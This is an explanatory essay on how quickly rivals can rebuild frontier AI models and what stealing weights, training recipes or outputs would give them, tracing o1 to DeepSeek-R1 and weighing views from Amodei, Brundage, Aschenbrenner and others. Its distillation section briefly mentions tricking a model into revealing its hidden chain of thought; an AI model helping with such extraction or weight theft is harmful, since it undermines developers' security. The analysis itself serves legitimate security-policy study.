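# How quickly rivals can rebuild reasoning training and large-scale pretraining, and what only theft would give them

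## What goes into a frontier model, and what can be copied or stolen

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence system that matches or exceeds the best existing systems when it is built. Most are large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training produces a very large file of learned numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone who has that file can run the model and train it further, which makes it an obvious target for competitors and foreign intelligence services.

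A rival can also try to build an equal model. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI showed o1, its first reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about four months later. Some observers conclude that rivals will soon rebuild whatever a leading laboratory makes, so guarding its weights does little good. Others answer that DeepSeek rebuilt only the reasoning training quickly, and that the large model it builds on is much harder to match. Who is right depends on what the parts of such a model are and what each costs.

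### How developers make a reasoning model

Pretraining is the first training run and usually the largest. The model starts with random weights and works through trillions of tokens of text, predicting each token from the ones before it. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. Developers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), or more loosely in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one specialised chip. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023.

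Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then kept going, with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from the same base model, answered in two sentences and stopped.

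Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and it normally begins with fine-tuning on examples. The model still predicts the next token, but the text is now selected questions with good answers, so the model picks up the habit of answering. OpenAI's InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 such examples in 2022. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other companies' models, including GPT-4o. Many developers add preference tuning, in which people or models compare pairs of answers. A separate reward model learns to score answers as those judges would, and developers train the main model to produce answers that score higher. Preference tuning mostly affects tone and helpfulness.

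Reasoning models owe their name to a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a task several times, and an automatic check marks each attempt, for instance by comparing a number with the known answer or by running a program against tests. The algorithm then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failures less so. DeepSeek set out its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and each attempt received an "advantage", its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

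A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0 (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting), and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the question contributes nothing to learning. Developers therefore need a large supply of tasks that the model solves sometimes but not always.

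An RL environment is a set of tasks with an automatic check, and much of the labour goes into the check. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It collected more than 7,000 programming-contest problems whose original tests were not public, so it had an earlier DeepSeek model write programs to generate new ones. It kept only the tests that known correct solutions passed and known wrong solutions failed.

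Actual recipes alternate between the stages. The table follows R1 from start to finish. The post-training details come from *DeepSeek-R1*, and the pretraining GPU-hours come from Lambert.

| Stage | What DeepSeek put in | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 2.8 million GPU-hours and trillions of tokens of text | The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base |
| First fine-tuning | Thousands of worked solutions from a trial model, R1-Zero, in a style that human annotators helped to set | A model that reasons in readable prose |
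| First reinforcement learning | Checkable tasks, from a pool of about 80,000 in mathematics, programming, science and logic | A strong but narrow reasoning model |
| Second fine-tuning | About 600,000 correct solutions, mostly to mathematics and programming problems, and 200,000 examples on other subjects | A general-purpose reasoning model |
| Second reinforcement learning | More checkable tasks, plus general questions that reward models scored | R1 |

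The second fine-tuning used 800,000 examples, or about 4.3 billion tokens, compared with trillions in pretraining. Lambert puts R1's reinforcement learning at 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the base model's total, though he adds that post-training has since become a far larger share of the work. He also estimates that the technical teams behind such models have tens to hundreds of people.

Cost figures for a final training run leave out the failed experiments before it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek reported $5.6 million of training compute for V3's final run and stated that this excluded earlier research. Outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A developer learns what works from the failed experiments, and a rival may want that knowledge as much as the model.

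### What a rival might obtain

The weights are the most complete of these products because they embody the compute, the data and the methods. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the architecture (the layout of the network that the numbers fit into), which the thief may be able to infer from the file, and enough computing power to run the model, which is cheap by comparison. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the RAND study's first author, called these remaining requirements "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights. The developer also can't monitor the thief's use of the model, because the thief runs it on separate machines.

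Frontier weights take up terabytes and sit on the developer's servers. Unless the developer publishes them, as DeepSeek did with R1, a rival needs a break-in or an insider to get them. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to train a model well, are harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study a slightly wider category, "algorithmic insights", which includes techniques, methods and design know-how but not weights or raw data. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a compact idea can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. Experts consulted for the study rated spying through people and other routes outside computer networks as highly feasible for both weak and strong attackers. *Why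 I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay from AI policy researcher Miles Brundage's newsletter, notes that staff also take secrets with them when they change employers.

Some methods are visible to anyone who uses the model. Users can see that a reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept of reasoning models as their example of an insight that outsiders easily notice. A subtle training trick, however, may leave no visible trace. A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which is too much to memorize, so a rival would probably need an intrusion or a willing insider to get it.

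Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen training recipe still requires chips, data and capable engineers. But the recipe can improve every model the recipient trains afterwards. Secrets also exist before the weights they lead to. *Lock Down the Labs*, part of Situational Awareness, an essay series on the race towards human-level AI, argues that secrets therefore need strong protection years sooner than weights do.

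A rival can get some training data and RL environments on its own, but would have to steal others. RAND observes that developers often scrape training text from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. A rival can do the same. DeepSeek took its contest problems from public websites. The leader's filtered mixture of text, its users' conversations and the environments its staff have built are private, so a rival would again need a break-in or an insider to get them.

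Any customer can question a model on public sale, save the answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. Companies also use distillation on their own models. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 in which a developer trains separate specialist models, nine for the Chinese model Kimi K3, and then distils them into one. It is awkward to prevent outsiders from distilling a model, and *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* argues that defences against it tend to make the product less useful. However, distillation gives a rival answers and not weights, so the rival still needs its own model to train, and outsiders can't collect answers from a model that the leader keeps in-house.

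Computing power cannot leak in any of these ways; a rival has to buy, rent or build it. Stolen weights are attractive in large part because they would give a rival the result of a pretraining run even if it lacks the chips to carry one out.

### Why defenders may settle for delay

No published standard guarantees protection against the strongest states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five security levels for algorithmic insights and define the highest as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable attackers. Reaching even that level would require networks with no outside connection, vetted staff, travel restrictions and possibly on-site living quarters, and the preparations could take years.

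Defenders who cannot rule out theft may try to delay it. Delay matters only until the rival has built an equal model, or come close enough with the help of copied outputs, because after that a stolen model adds little to what it can already do. The value of security therefore depends partly on how long the rival would need to catch up without theft.

### How to measure a lag

A lag is the time between a leading model reaching some level of ability and a rival's model reaching it. Ability is normally measured with a set of tests or an index that combines many of them, and the lag depends on which tests are used, because a rival can catch up in programming and still trail in mathematics. It also depends on the direction of measurement. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), an analysis of Kimi K3, distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader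 was at the rival's present level, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the rival will need to reach the leader's present level. The forward-looking gap is a forecast until the rival reaches that level.

In an invented example, laboratory A releases a model that scores 50 on 1 March 2030 and another that scores 70 on 1 December 2030. Its rival, laboratory B, reaches 50 on 1 December 2030 and 70 on 1 December 2031. In December 2030, the backward-looking gap is nine months, because A reached 50 nine months earlier. The forward-looking gap, which can be measured only once B reaches 70, is twelve months. The gaps differ because A went from 50 to 70 in nine months and B took a year.

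Now suppose that A's staff had the 70-point model running internally from 1 September 2030, and that B finished its own on 1 November 2031, a month before releasing it. Measured by internal completion, the forward-looking gap is fourteen months. These are the dates to use for the security question, because a thief can take weights as soon as they exist. If B steals A's model in May 2031, it gains six months. A's defences can keep B from having a 70-point model only until November 2031, when B finishes its own.

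In that example, B's fourteen months are also its rebuild time, the time a rival needs to match a given model's ability without stealing its weights. Observed lags are a less certain guide to rebuild time, because a rival that has secretly stolen weights will look faster than it could have been alone, and one that has used its chips for other work will look slower.

The leader's and rival's models seldom have the same score, so analysts either bracket the gap using the leader's models that score just above and just below the rival's, or fit a trend line to each side and compare the lines, which smooths over sudden jumps. The estimated gap can also differ a good deal depending on whether analysts look backward or forward. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* puts Kimi K3 about four to five months behind looking backward, while its central forecasts for a Chinese model to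 match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview range from about nine to eleven months after that model's release.

Those figures rest on public dates, usually the only ones available. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its employees had access to a version six weeks earlier, on 24 February. The analysis used the April date because the earlier version may not have matched the launched one and comparable dates for other models are mostly missing. Public dates understate a laboratory's lead when it holds back its best model for longer than its rivals hold back theirs. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the real danger to American security is the theft of such internal models.

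## Three views on whether rivals need to steal

Some people expect rivals to rebuild everything, while others think only the reasoning training was easy to rebuild. Both groups accept the same dates for o1 and R1 but draw opposite conclusions about security. A third view, which gained ground in 2026, is that followers make much of their progress by training on the leader's answers, which they can do without access to the leader's weights.

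### Rivals will rebuild the model anyway

The case for expecting quick rebuilding runs as follows:

1. Once one laboratory has shown that something is possible, others can find it much faster, because they know what to look for.
2. The ideas behind it spread through papers, through staff who change employers and through the product itself.
3. Rivals matched o1 within months.

Conclusion: rivals will soon rebuild whatever a leading laboratory makes, so delaying the theft of its weights buys little.

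Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in December 2024 that "it is (relatively) easy to copy something that you know works", and that doing something new and risky is extremely hard. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, a newsletter article from early 2025, quotes him alongside Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher. Hendrycks argued that o1 itself was the main help to OpenAI's followers, because it proved that the approach worked and prompted other companies to set up teams to replicate it. He suspected that further hints, such as which lines of research had failed, leaked slowly through conversations at parties in San Francisco. He estimated that a team probably needs a few months once it has the idea.

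In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticise what they call "nonproliferation". These policies limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example through chip export controls, licences for developers or bans on publishing weights. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such policies can't hold for long, because many organisations already share their complete code, data and training methods. They add that even a high training cost is insignificant to a state or a rich company, and that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering it.

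In their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they see no physical bottleneck for AI equivalent to the enriched uranium a nuclear bomb depends on, which is hard to get around. They expect adversaries to match frontier abilities "within months". If nonproliferation can delay adversaries by a few months at most, they conclude, governments should put resilience first, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could build resilience by, for example, testing the software of hospitals and power grids for flaws and screening orders for synthetic biology materials more closely.

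Neither essay is mainly about guarding weights. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor include a leak of weights among the shocks they want society to prepare for. Their argument extends naturally to weight security, but they don't say that a laboratory should leave its models unguarded.

Sytsma's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), written for RAND, puts similar reasoning into an economic model. Each actor weighs the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. After someone demonstrates the capability, the cost falls, so more actors find it worth acquiring, and a government may eventually be unable to police them all. Sytsma concludes that export controls and similar tools buy a limited window of time. He still considers that window worth having, and recommends using it to build safeguards around the materials and other inputs that turn a capability into harm.

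Supporters of the rebuilding argument can point to a parallel in biology. In late 2020, Google's laboratory DeepMind presented results from AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, but at first disclosed little about the method. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which was almost as accurate. Anson Ho cites this reconstruction in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. He links it to a "four minute mile" effect, in which one team's success convinces others that the goal is within reach, so they put more effort into it.

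The AlphaFold case is good evidence that ideas spread quickly, but a university group could afford to train the model, so hardware was not much of an obstacle. Similarly, Hendrycks wrote that replicating o1 takes little computing power "on top of a good base model", so his estimate of a few months assumes a rival already has such a model, as DeepSeek did once it had V3.

The "few months" in Kapoor and Narayanan's follow-up measures how long an ability takes to become publicly available, not how long rivals take to rebuild it. Because they are concerned with misuse, they count an ability as publicly available once people can download a comparable model or use one through a developer's service. A paying customer may be able to misuse a model through such a service, but a rival that wants to run and retrain its own copy still has to build or steal one.

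How much theft matters also depends on whether the concern is one dangerous ability or who is ahead. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two consequences of cheaper training. More actors can afford to reach a given level of performance (the "access effect"), and every actor can reach a higher level than before (the "performance effect"). A government that fears one ability has only limited time before the access effect makes it widely available. In a contest between laboratories, however, the leader will have improved further by the time a rival reaches its earlier level, so its newest weights will again be worth stealing.

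People can also agree on how many months a lead will last but disagree about how much those months matter. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a short delay can give defenders time to prepare. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks even a lead of months could be militarily decisive once AI systems can do AI research themselves, as he writes in Situational Awareness.

In *Security* (2025), a conference talk, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on protecting AI laboratories against the strongest states, argued that security would still matter if China caught up. She said that two evenly matched rivals would have strong incentives to sabotage each other's systems, and that other countries with capable hackers would still want to attack them. The argument that rivals can rebuild a model quickly applies only to those with the means to do so. A state with skilled spies but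 few chips might be able to get one only by stealing it.

### The separate claim that nobody can protect the weights

Others oppose heavy spending on security because they expect it to fail. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made this argument in a July 2024 essay defending the company's practice of publishing its models' weights. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway*, he wrote that America's adversaries are great at espionage, that it is relatively easy to steal a model that fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are far from making it harder. He argued that keeping models closed would therefore fail to keep them from China, while shutting out American allies and smaller organisations.

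Zuckerberg has since gone back and forth on releasing open models. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, because AI far beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns (Fortune, 2025). By August 2026 he was saying that Meta would resume releasing some open models (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage uses "security doomers" as a half-joking name for people who think AI systems can't be protected from sophisticated states, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Doomers and people who expect rivals to rebuild the systems quickly can both conclude that security isn't worth the effort, but their arguments need different answers. Zuckerberg assumed that rivals would want the weights enough to steal them, while someone who expects quick rebuilding thinks they hardly need to.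 Proof that a laboratory could keep out the best spies would refute the doomers but not the rebuilding argument. If rebuilding were proved to take years, the rebuilding argument would fail and the doomers' claim would become more alarming.

Brundage replies to the doomers that weights are easier to protect than most secrets. They fill a very large file, so engineers can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the building. Almost nobody needs direct access to them, including most researchers at the company. He compares them with the private keys that underpin secure connections on the internet, which owners routinely keep safe even though they would be worth billions to a thief. Algorithmic secrets leak far more easily, and he expects that protecting a large share of them would cost too much.

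His aim is to make stealing a model much more expensive than recreating it. He thinks nuclear security has achieved something like this, so building a bomb makes more sense than stealing one. By that standard, the harder a model is to rebuild, the more security it needs. A model that a rival could match for a few million dollars would need far less protection than one that would cost billions.

### Scale takes too long to match

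Brundage and others believe that rebuilding will be hard. Their reasoning, assembled from several texts, is this:

1. A model's ability depends heavily on the computing power that goes into it, and the leaders have far more than most of their followers.
2. Rivals could copy o1 quickly because reasoning training was new and every company was still spending little on it.
3. They also needed a strong pretrained model to start from.
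4. Better methods don't make up for a large shortage of computing power, because the leaders benefit from them too.

Conclusion: rivals cannot soon match a leading model by their own efforts, so its weights are worth guarding.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the argument about timing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, days after R1 appeared. He started from the observation that spending more on training brings steadily better results. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods and hardware lower the price of each level. He guessed that the price was falling about fourfold a year, but expected companies to put the savings into stronger models and keep spending more.

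Occasionally a new kind of training starts a new scaling curve. Amodei placed reasoning training at the very beginning of one, where raising the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. He argued that several companies could therefore produce good reasoning models for now, if they started from a strong pretrained model, and that making R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap". He called this a "crossover point" and predicted that it would end quickly as companies raised spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

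DeepSeek's reported cost for V3 was also low, but Amodei argued from a rough calculation that it required no breakthrough. At the usual rate of cost decline, a model equal to the American ones of about a year earlier should have cost three to four times less than they did. He judged V3 to be worse than those models, by a margin equivalent to about a factor of two in cost. Together, these factors imply a cost about eight times lower, and he thought DeepSeek's figure was at best in line with that. The judgement about quality is his own, and he was assessing a competitor while defending American controls on chip exports to China.

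Amodei's own dates also complicate his argument that scale protects a leader. He described V3 as close to American models seven to ten months older. That gap is longer than the four months between o1 and R1 but still less than a year, and DeepSeek built V3 with far fewer chips than the millions he thought it would take to make AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything. He argued that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but would struggle to hide a hundred billion. His argument is therefore mostly a forecast about models larger than the ones DeepSeek had matched.

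Ho returned to the question in April 2026, with more evidence available. He asked whether companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power could compete with them. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho considered three ways to compensate and asked whether each helps the poorer companies much more than the richer ones, since one that helps both equally would leave a tenfold gap unchanged.

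Ho thinks invention is more likely to widen the gap between richer and poorer companies than to narrow it. Researchers need computing power to find out which ideas work, and experiments account for most of what the laboratories spend on it. Some inventions also help more as models grow, and Ho gives the example of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Richer companies pay more for talent too. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. A poorer company might still invent better methods, because scarcity pushes it to be efficient and it can try a risky idea for less money than a company whose every training run is enormous. DeepSeek produced several well-known inventions, including the technique it used for R1, which scores each attempt against its group.

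Rivals can copy the leaders' methods, as they did with o1 and AlphaFold 2. Ho accepts both examples but doubts that such copying can offset a tenfold disadvantage. Even a follower that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leaders kept working. In practice, it must also find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so learning from others has not removed their need to do research. Leading laboratories also copy their followers, whose published papers and models they study.

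Ho thinks training on the leaders' outputs is the most promising of the three. From patchy evidence, he guesses that it could let a follower use several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. This method favours followers because only they have stronger models to learn from. But a leader can keep its best model to itself, and broad reasoning ability seems to require reinforcement learning in which a model learns from its own attempts. He expects followers to need their own environments and training runs.

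Ho calls his evidence limited and does not rule out another surprise on the scale of reasoning models. He also asks whether poorer companies can compete at the frontier, which is a different question from the one a defender faces, because a company that never competes there may still match each leading model a year late. Ho notes that models with public weights have stayed a roughly constant distance behind the best closed ones. His argument gives good reasons to expect followers to remain behind, but it does not show by how many months.

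The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also supports this position and agrees that secrets leak. It thinks companies constantly take each other's algorithmic advances by hiring staff, reading papers and querying rival models. The group concludes that computing power determines who leads, since everyone ends up with much the same methods. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. Yet its scenario puts China only three to six months behind through 2028, because it assumes that China gathers most of its chips into one project while American chips stay divided among rival companies.

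Amodei and Ho were writing about competition and barely mention theft. Amodei argued that if China could not obtain millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the strongest models. One contributor to *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an online discussion of his essay, objected that China and several other countries could by default steal the first such models almost immediately, though they might lack the chips to run them on a competitive scale. If scale is so hard to match, a laboratory that relies on it has more reason to protect its weights.

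Brundage argues that even if DeepSeek had replicated o1 for only a few million dollars, OpenAI's larger GPT-4.5 certainly cost more and, with large-scale reinforcement learning added, would be far more capable than DeepSeek's models. He concedes that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main contest. But he thinks some weights will always be worth protecting, because they cost billions or were trained on very sensitive data, and that the technology to protect them has to be ready in time.

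### Aschenbrenner's case for guarding secrets first

Aschenbrenner also wants to protect a lead, but in 2024, months before o1, he argued that secrets were the more urgent concern:

1. A thief who took GPT-4's weights without the recipe behind them would not gain much.
2. Developers of ever larger models will run short of text to train on, so further progress depends on new methods, such as reinforcement learning, which the laboratories are working out now.
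3. The leading laboratories have stopped publishing their methods, so a country that keeps them secret could be years ahead.

Conclusion: algorithmic secrets need the strongest protection at once, and weights need it by the time models approach human ability.

He estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude, or about threefold, each year. A rival cut off from new methods would therefore need ten times as much computing power to keep up after two years, and a hundred times as much after four. He thought a breakthrough to a new kind of training could be worth even more. For this reason, he considered protecting secrets more important than the chip controls the American government was concentrating on.

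Part of the argument proved correct. Reinforcement learning did become the next major source of progress, and OpenAI did not keep the method to itself for long. But four months is much shorter than a lead of years. At a rate of threefold a year, four months of ordinary progress in algorithms is equivalent to having only about 1.5 times as much computing power.

How badly this damages Aschenbrenner's case depends on how DeepSeek caught up. He predicted a large American lead only if the laboratories stopped leaking, so he can reply that his warning came true if hints from San Francisco made the difference. But tighter secrecy would have gained OpenAI little after o1's release if DeepSeek worked from the public demonstration and its own research. Hendrycks noted that DeepSeek's 2024 papers showed it was already pursuing reinforcement learning for reasoning. The Second Thoughts article, which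 collected rumours of cheating from the time, found no evidence that an employee had passed on trade secrets. Nobody outside the companies can rule out leaks, but DeepSeek does not seem to have needed stolen methods.

Secrecy may have achieved more before o1 launched. OpenAI had worked on the techniques behind it for years, and rumours about the project had spread under the names Q* and Strawberry, yet no competitor released a comparable model first. A method is probably worth most to its owner, and to a spy, while outsiders still doubt that it works. Aschenbrenner's case is therefore stronger for unreleased research than for the methods behind a product already on sale. His low estimate of the value of weights applied to GPT-4. He most feared the theft of a model that could automate AI research.

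### Rivals train on the leader's answers

The newest position shifts attention from break-ins to ordinary use of the product. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published in June by the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, contains the following argument:

1. A model's answers reflect its abilities, so a developer that trains on them can make larger gains at each step than it would alone.
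2. Chinese developers are collecting answers from American models on a large scale, in breach of the providers' restrictions.
3. They don't need the weights to do this, so measures that protect the weights don't stop them.

Conclusion: an American laboratory that secures only its weights leaves its followers a reliable way to stay close behind.

The White House's science and technology office took a similar position in an April 2026 memorandum, which described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. A stronger version of the claim is that followers neither rebuild nor steal, because copying outputs is enough. CNAS does not go that far. It treats distillation, industrial espionage and efforts to obtain more chips as parts of China's response to its shortage of computing power.

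CNAS describes four ways a developer can use a stronger model to train its own. The developer can ask the model to write new training material, trick it into revealing the chain of thought that its owner hides, have it remove errors and duplicates from existing data, or have it grade a weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading matters because many valuable tasks are hard to check. A simple program can verify a sum, but only a very capable judge can tell whether a model has correctly translated a large piece of software into another programming language. Some of this material can also go into pretraining, so distillation might reduce the cost of the base model as well as the cost of post-training.

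Once one Chinese developer's model has acquired abilities from an American model, others can distil them from the Chinese model without approaching the American company. A provider that catches and bans one customer may therefore be too late to stop the abilities from spreading.

The evidence that companies do this is stronger than the evidence of how much it helps them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported campaigns, the largest of which involved millions of exchanges. CNAS infers the benefit partly from the companies' behaviour, arguing that capable firms in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to make this effort without some benefit. Their effort shows that they expect some return, but a modest one might be enough to justify it. CNAS also cites Chinese researchers who have described or implied a reliance on such shortcuts, and the relatively small size of China's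 industry for expert data and RL environments.

Measuring the effect directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. This would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require material that no outside analyst has. Test results don't settle the question. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles, but either distillation or a decision to spend scarce resources on commercially useful skills could produce that pattern.

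Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate how well distillation works. He had not seen conclusive evidence that R1 benefited from o1's outputs, and even if it did, it was still weaker than OpenAI's best models on various tests. He expects that distillation will sometimes fall short and an attacker will still want the weights, perhaps because the base model itself matters.

### Where the views part

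Hendrycks and Aschenbrenner disagree about how easily rivals could rebuild the recipe. Hendrycks thought a team with the right idea needed a few months and modest computing power, while Aschenbrenner expected unpublished methods to help as much as a far larger cluster of chips. Stealing the recipe would gain a rival little if many teams can reconstruct it from public information, but a great deal if only people with inside knowledge can.

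The significance of R1's speed also depends on how much the recipe relies on the base model. Hendrycks and Amodei both said the recipe needs a strong base model to succeed. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that pretraining has already produced, DeepSeek's four months cover only the last step of the work, and a rival with a weak base model could not repeat it. If reinforcement learning creates much of the ability, a good recipe could make up for weaker pretraining.

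The views also differ on whether reasoning training will stay cheap. Amodei's explanation of R1 implies that followers will find each later generation of reasoning models harder to match. Those who expect quick rebuilding see o1 as a normal case and expect better methods to keep reducing the cost of catching up.

The time a rival needs to match the leader's scale depends on how fast training costs fall and how large the gap is. Suppose a rival can spend only a tenth of what the leader spent on a model, and its budget never grows. If the cost of reaching that model's level falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, the rival can afford it after about 20 months. If the cost falls by a factor of only 1.68 a year, the rate he cites from a 2020 study of algorithmic progress alone, the wait is more than four years. The wait would be shorter if the rival's budget grew, and longer if it failed to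 learn the new methods.

If copying a model's outputs cuts the computing power a rival needs to a third, the 20 months in the same calculation shrink to about 10. If rivals have already copied this much, they are slower on their own than they look, and they would lag further behind a model that its owner never puts on sale than they have lagged so far.

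## How o1's reasoning training was rebuilt

The four-month figure in these arguments measures the time from OpenAI's announcement of o1 to DeepSeek's release of R1. Other starting dates give gaps of five weeks to about seven months. For security, the relevant starting date is when OpenAI first had the model.

### From o1-preview to R1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, as Metz reported in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* (2024). Customers could use only an early version, o1-preview. Previews of two Chinese reasoning models appeared in November, before OpenAI released the full o1. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, presented its reasoning model, Kimi k1.5.

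| Date | Release | Days after o1-preview | Days after the full o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 0 | |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 69 | |
| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 77 | |
| 5 December 2024 | Full o1 (OpenAI) | 84 | 0 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 | 130 | 46 |

OpenAI gave developers an updated o1 on 17 December, and DeepSeek compared R1 with that version. Only 34 days separate the two.

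At least one of the November previews was competitive with o1-preview in mathematics. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, QwQ-32B-Preview solved 50% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. OpenAI had reported 45% for o1-preview. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, QwQ scored 55% and o1-preview scored 73%.

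The 46 days between the releases of the full o1 and R1 mostly reflect OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1 in September, already included test scores for the full model. It also described a second model, which OpenAI had built by training o1 further in programming and had entered in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. OpenAI must therefore have had o1 for some time before the announcement. Thompson (2024), in *o1*, estimates that training ended in June, which would put R1 about seven months behind, but this is one outside commentator's guess.

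OpenAI's scores for o1 also rose during the autumn. In September it reported that the full o1 scored 74% on AIME and had a rating of 1,673 on Codeforces, a programming-contest site. The December version scored 79% and 2,061, and R1 scored 80% and 2,029. A thief who took o1 in September would therefore have had a model somewhat weaker than R1 on both tests, but up to 130 days sooner.

DeepSeek also had earlier work to build on in September. It had published its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, and Epoch AI (2025) observed that the company developed most of R1's ingredients gradually over that year. The 130 days therefore measure how long an experienced team needed to finish and release a model after seeing that the idea worked.

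### What OpenAI disclosed and what outsiders guessed

OpenAI's post said that o1 learned to use its chain of thought through large-scale reinforcement learning, but it didn't give the detailed method. Its graphs showed the model's AIME score rising steadily with more of this training, and also with more time to think about each question. The post included several complete chains of thought in which o1-preview broke problems into steps, noticed mistakes and tried other approaches. Users saw only a summary, and OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the full chains.

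A competitor could learn from this that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought was worth a serious investment. OpenAI did not reveal what it rewarded, which tasks it used or how it kept the training stable.

Many outsiders filled the gap with ideas from AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the world's best Go players. AlphaGo explores a branching tree of possible moves and uses a trained network to judge the resulting positions. A language model can search for a solution in the same way. It writes several possible next steps, a second model scores each one, and the search continues from the most promising. A model that scores individual steps, rather than only the final answer, is called a process reward model.

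*Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, December 2024) is a roadmap for reproducing o1 that includes both ideas. The researchers, from Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, divided the problem into four parts: giving the model human-like reasoning habits, designing rewards, searching for good solutions and learning from them. They treated search as o1's way of thinking, because search improves with more computing power and had succeeded in AlphaGo. They also favoured turning a single reward for the final answer into frequent rewards along the way. Alibaba's Marco-o1, released in November, likewise combined fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning with tree search.

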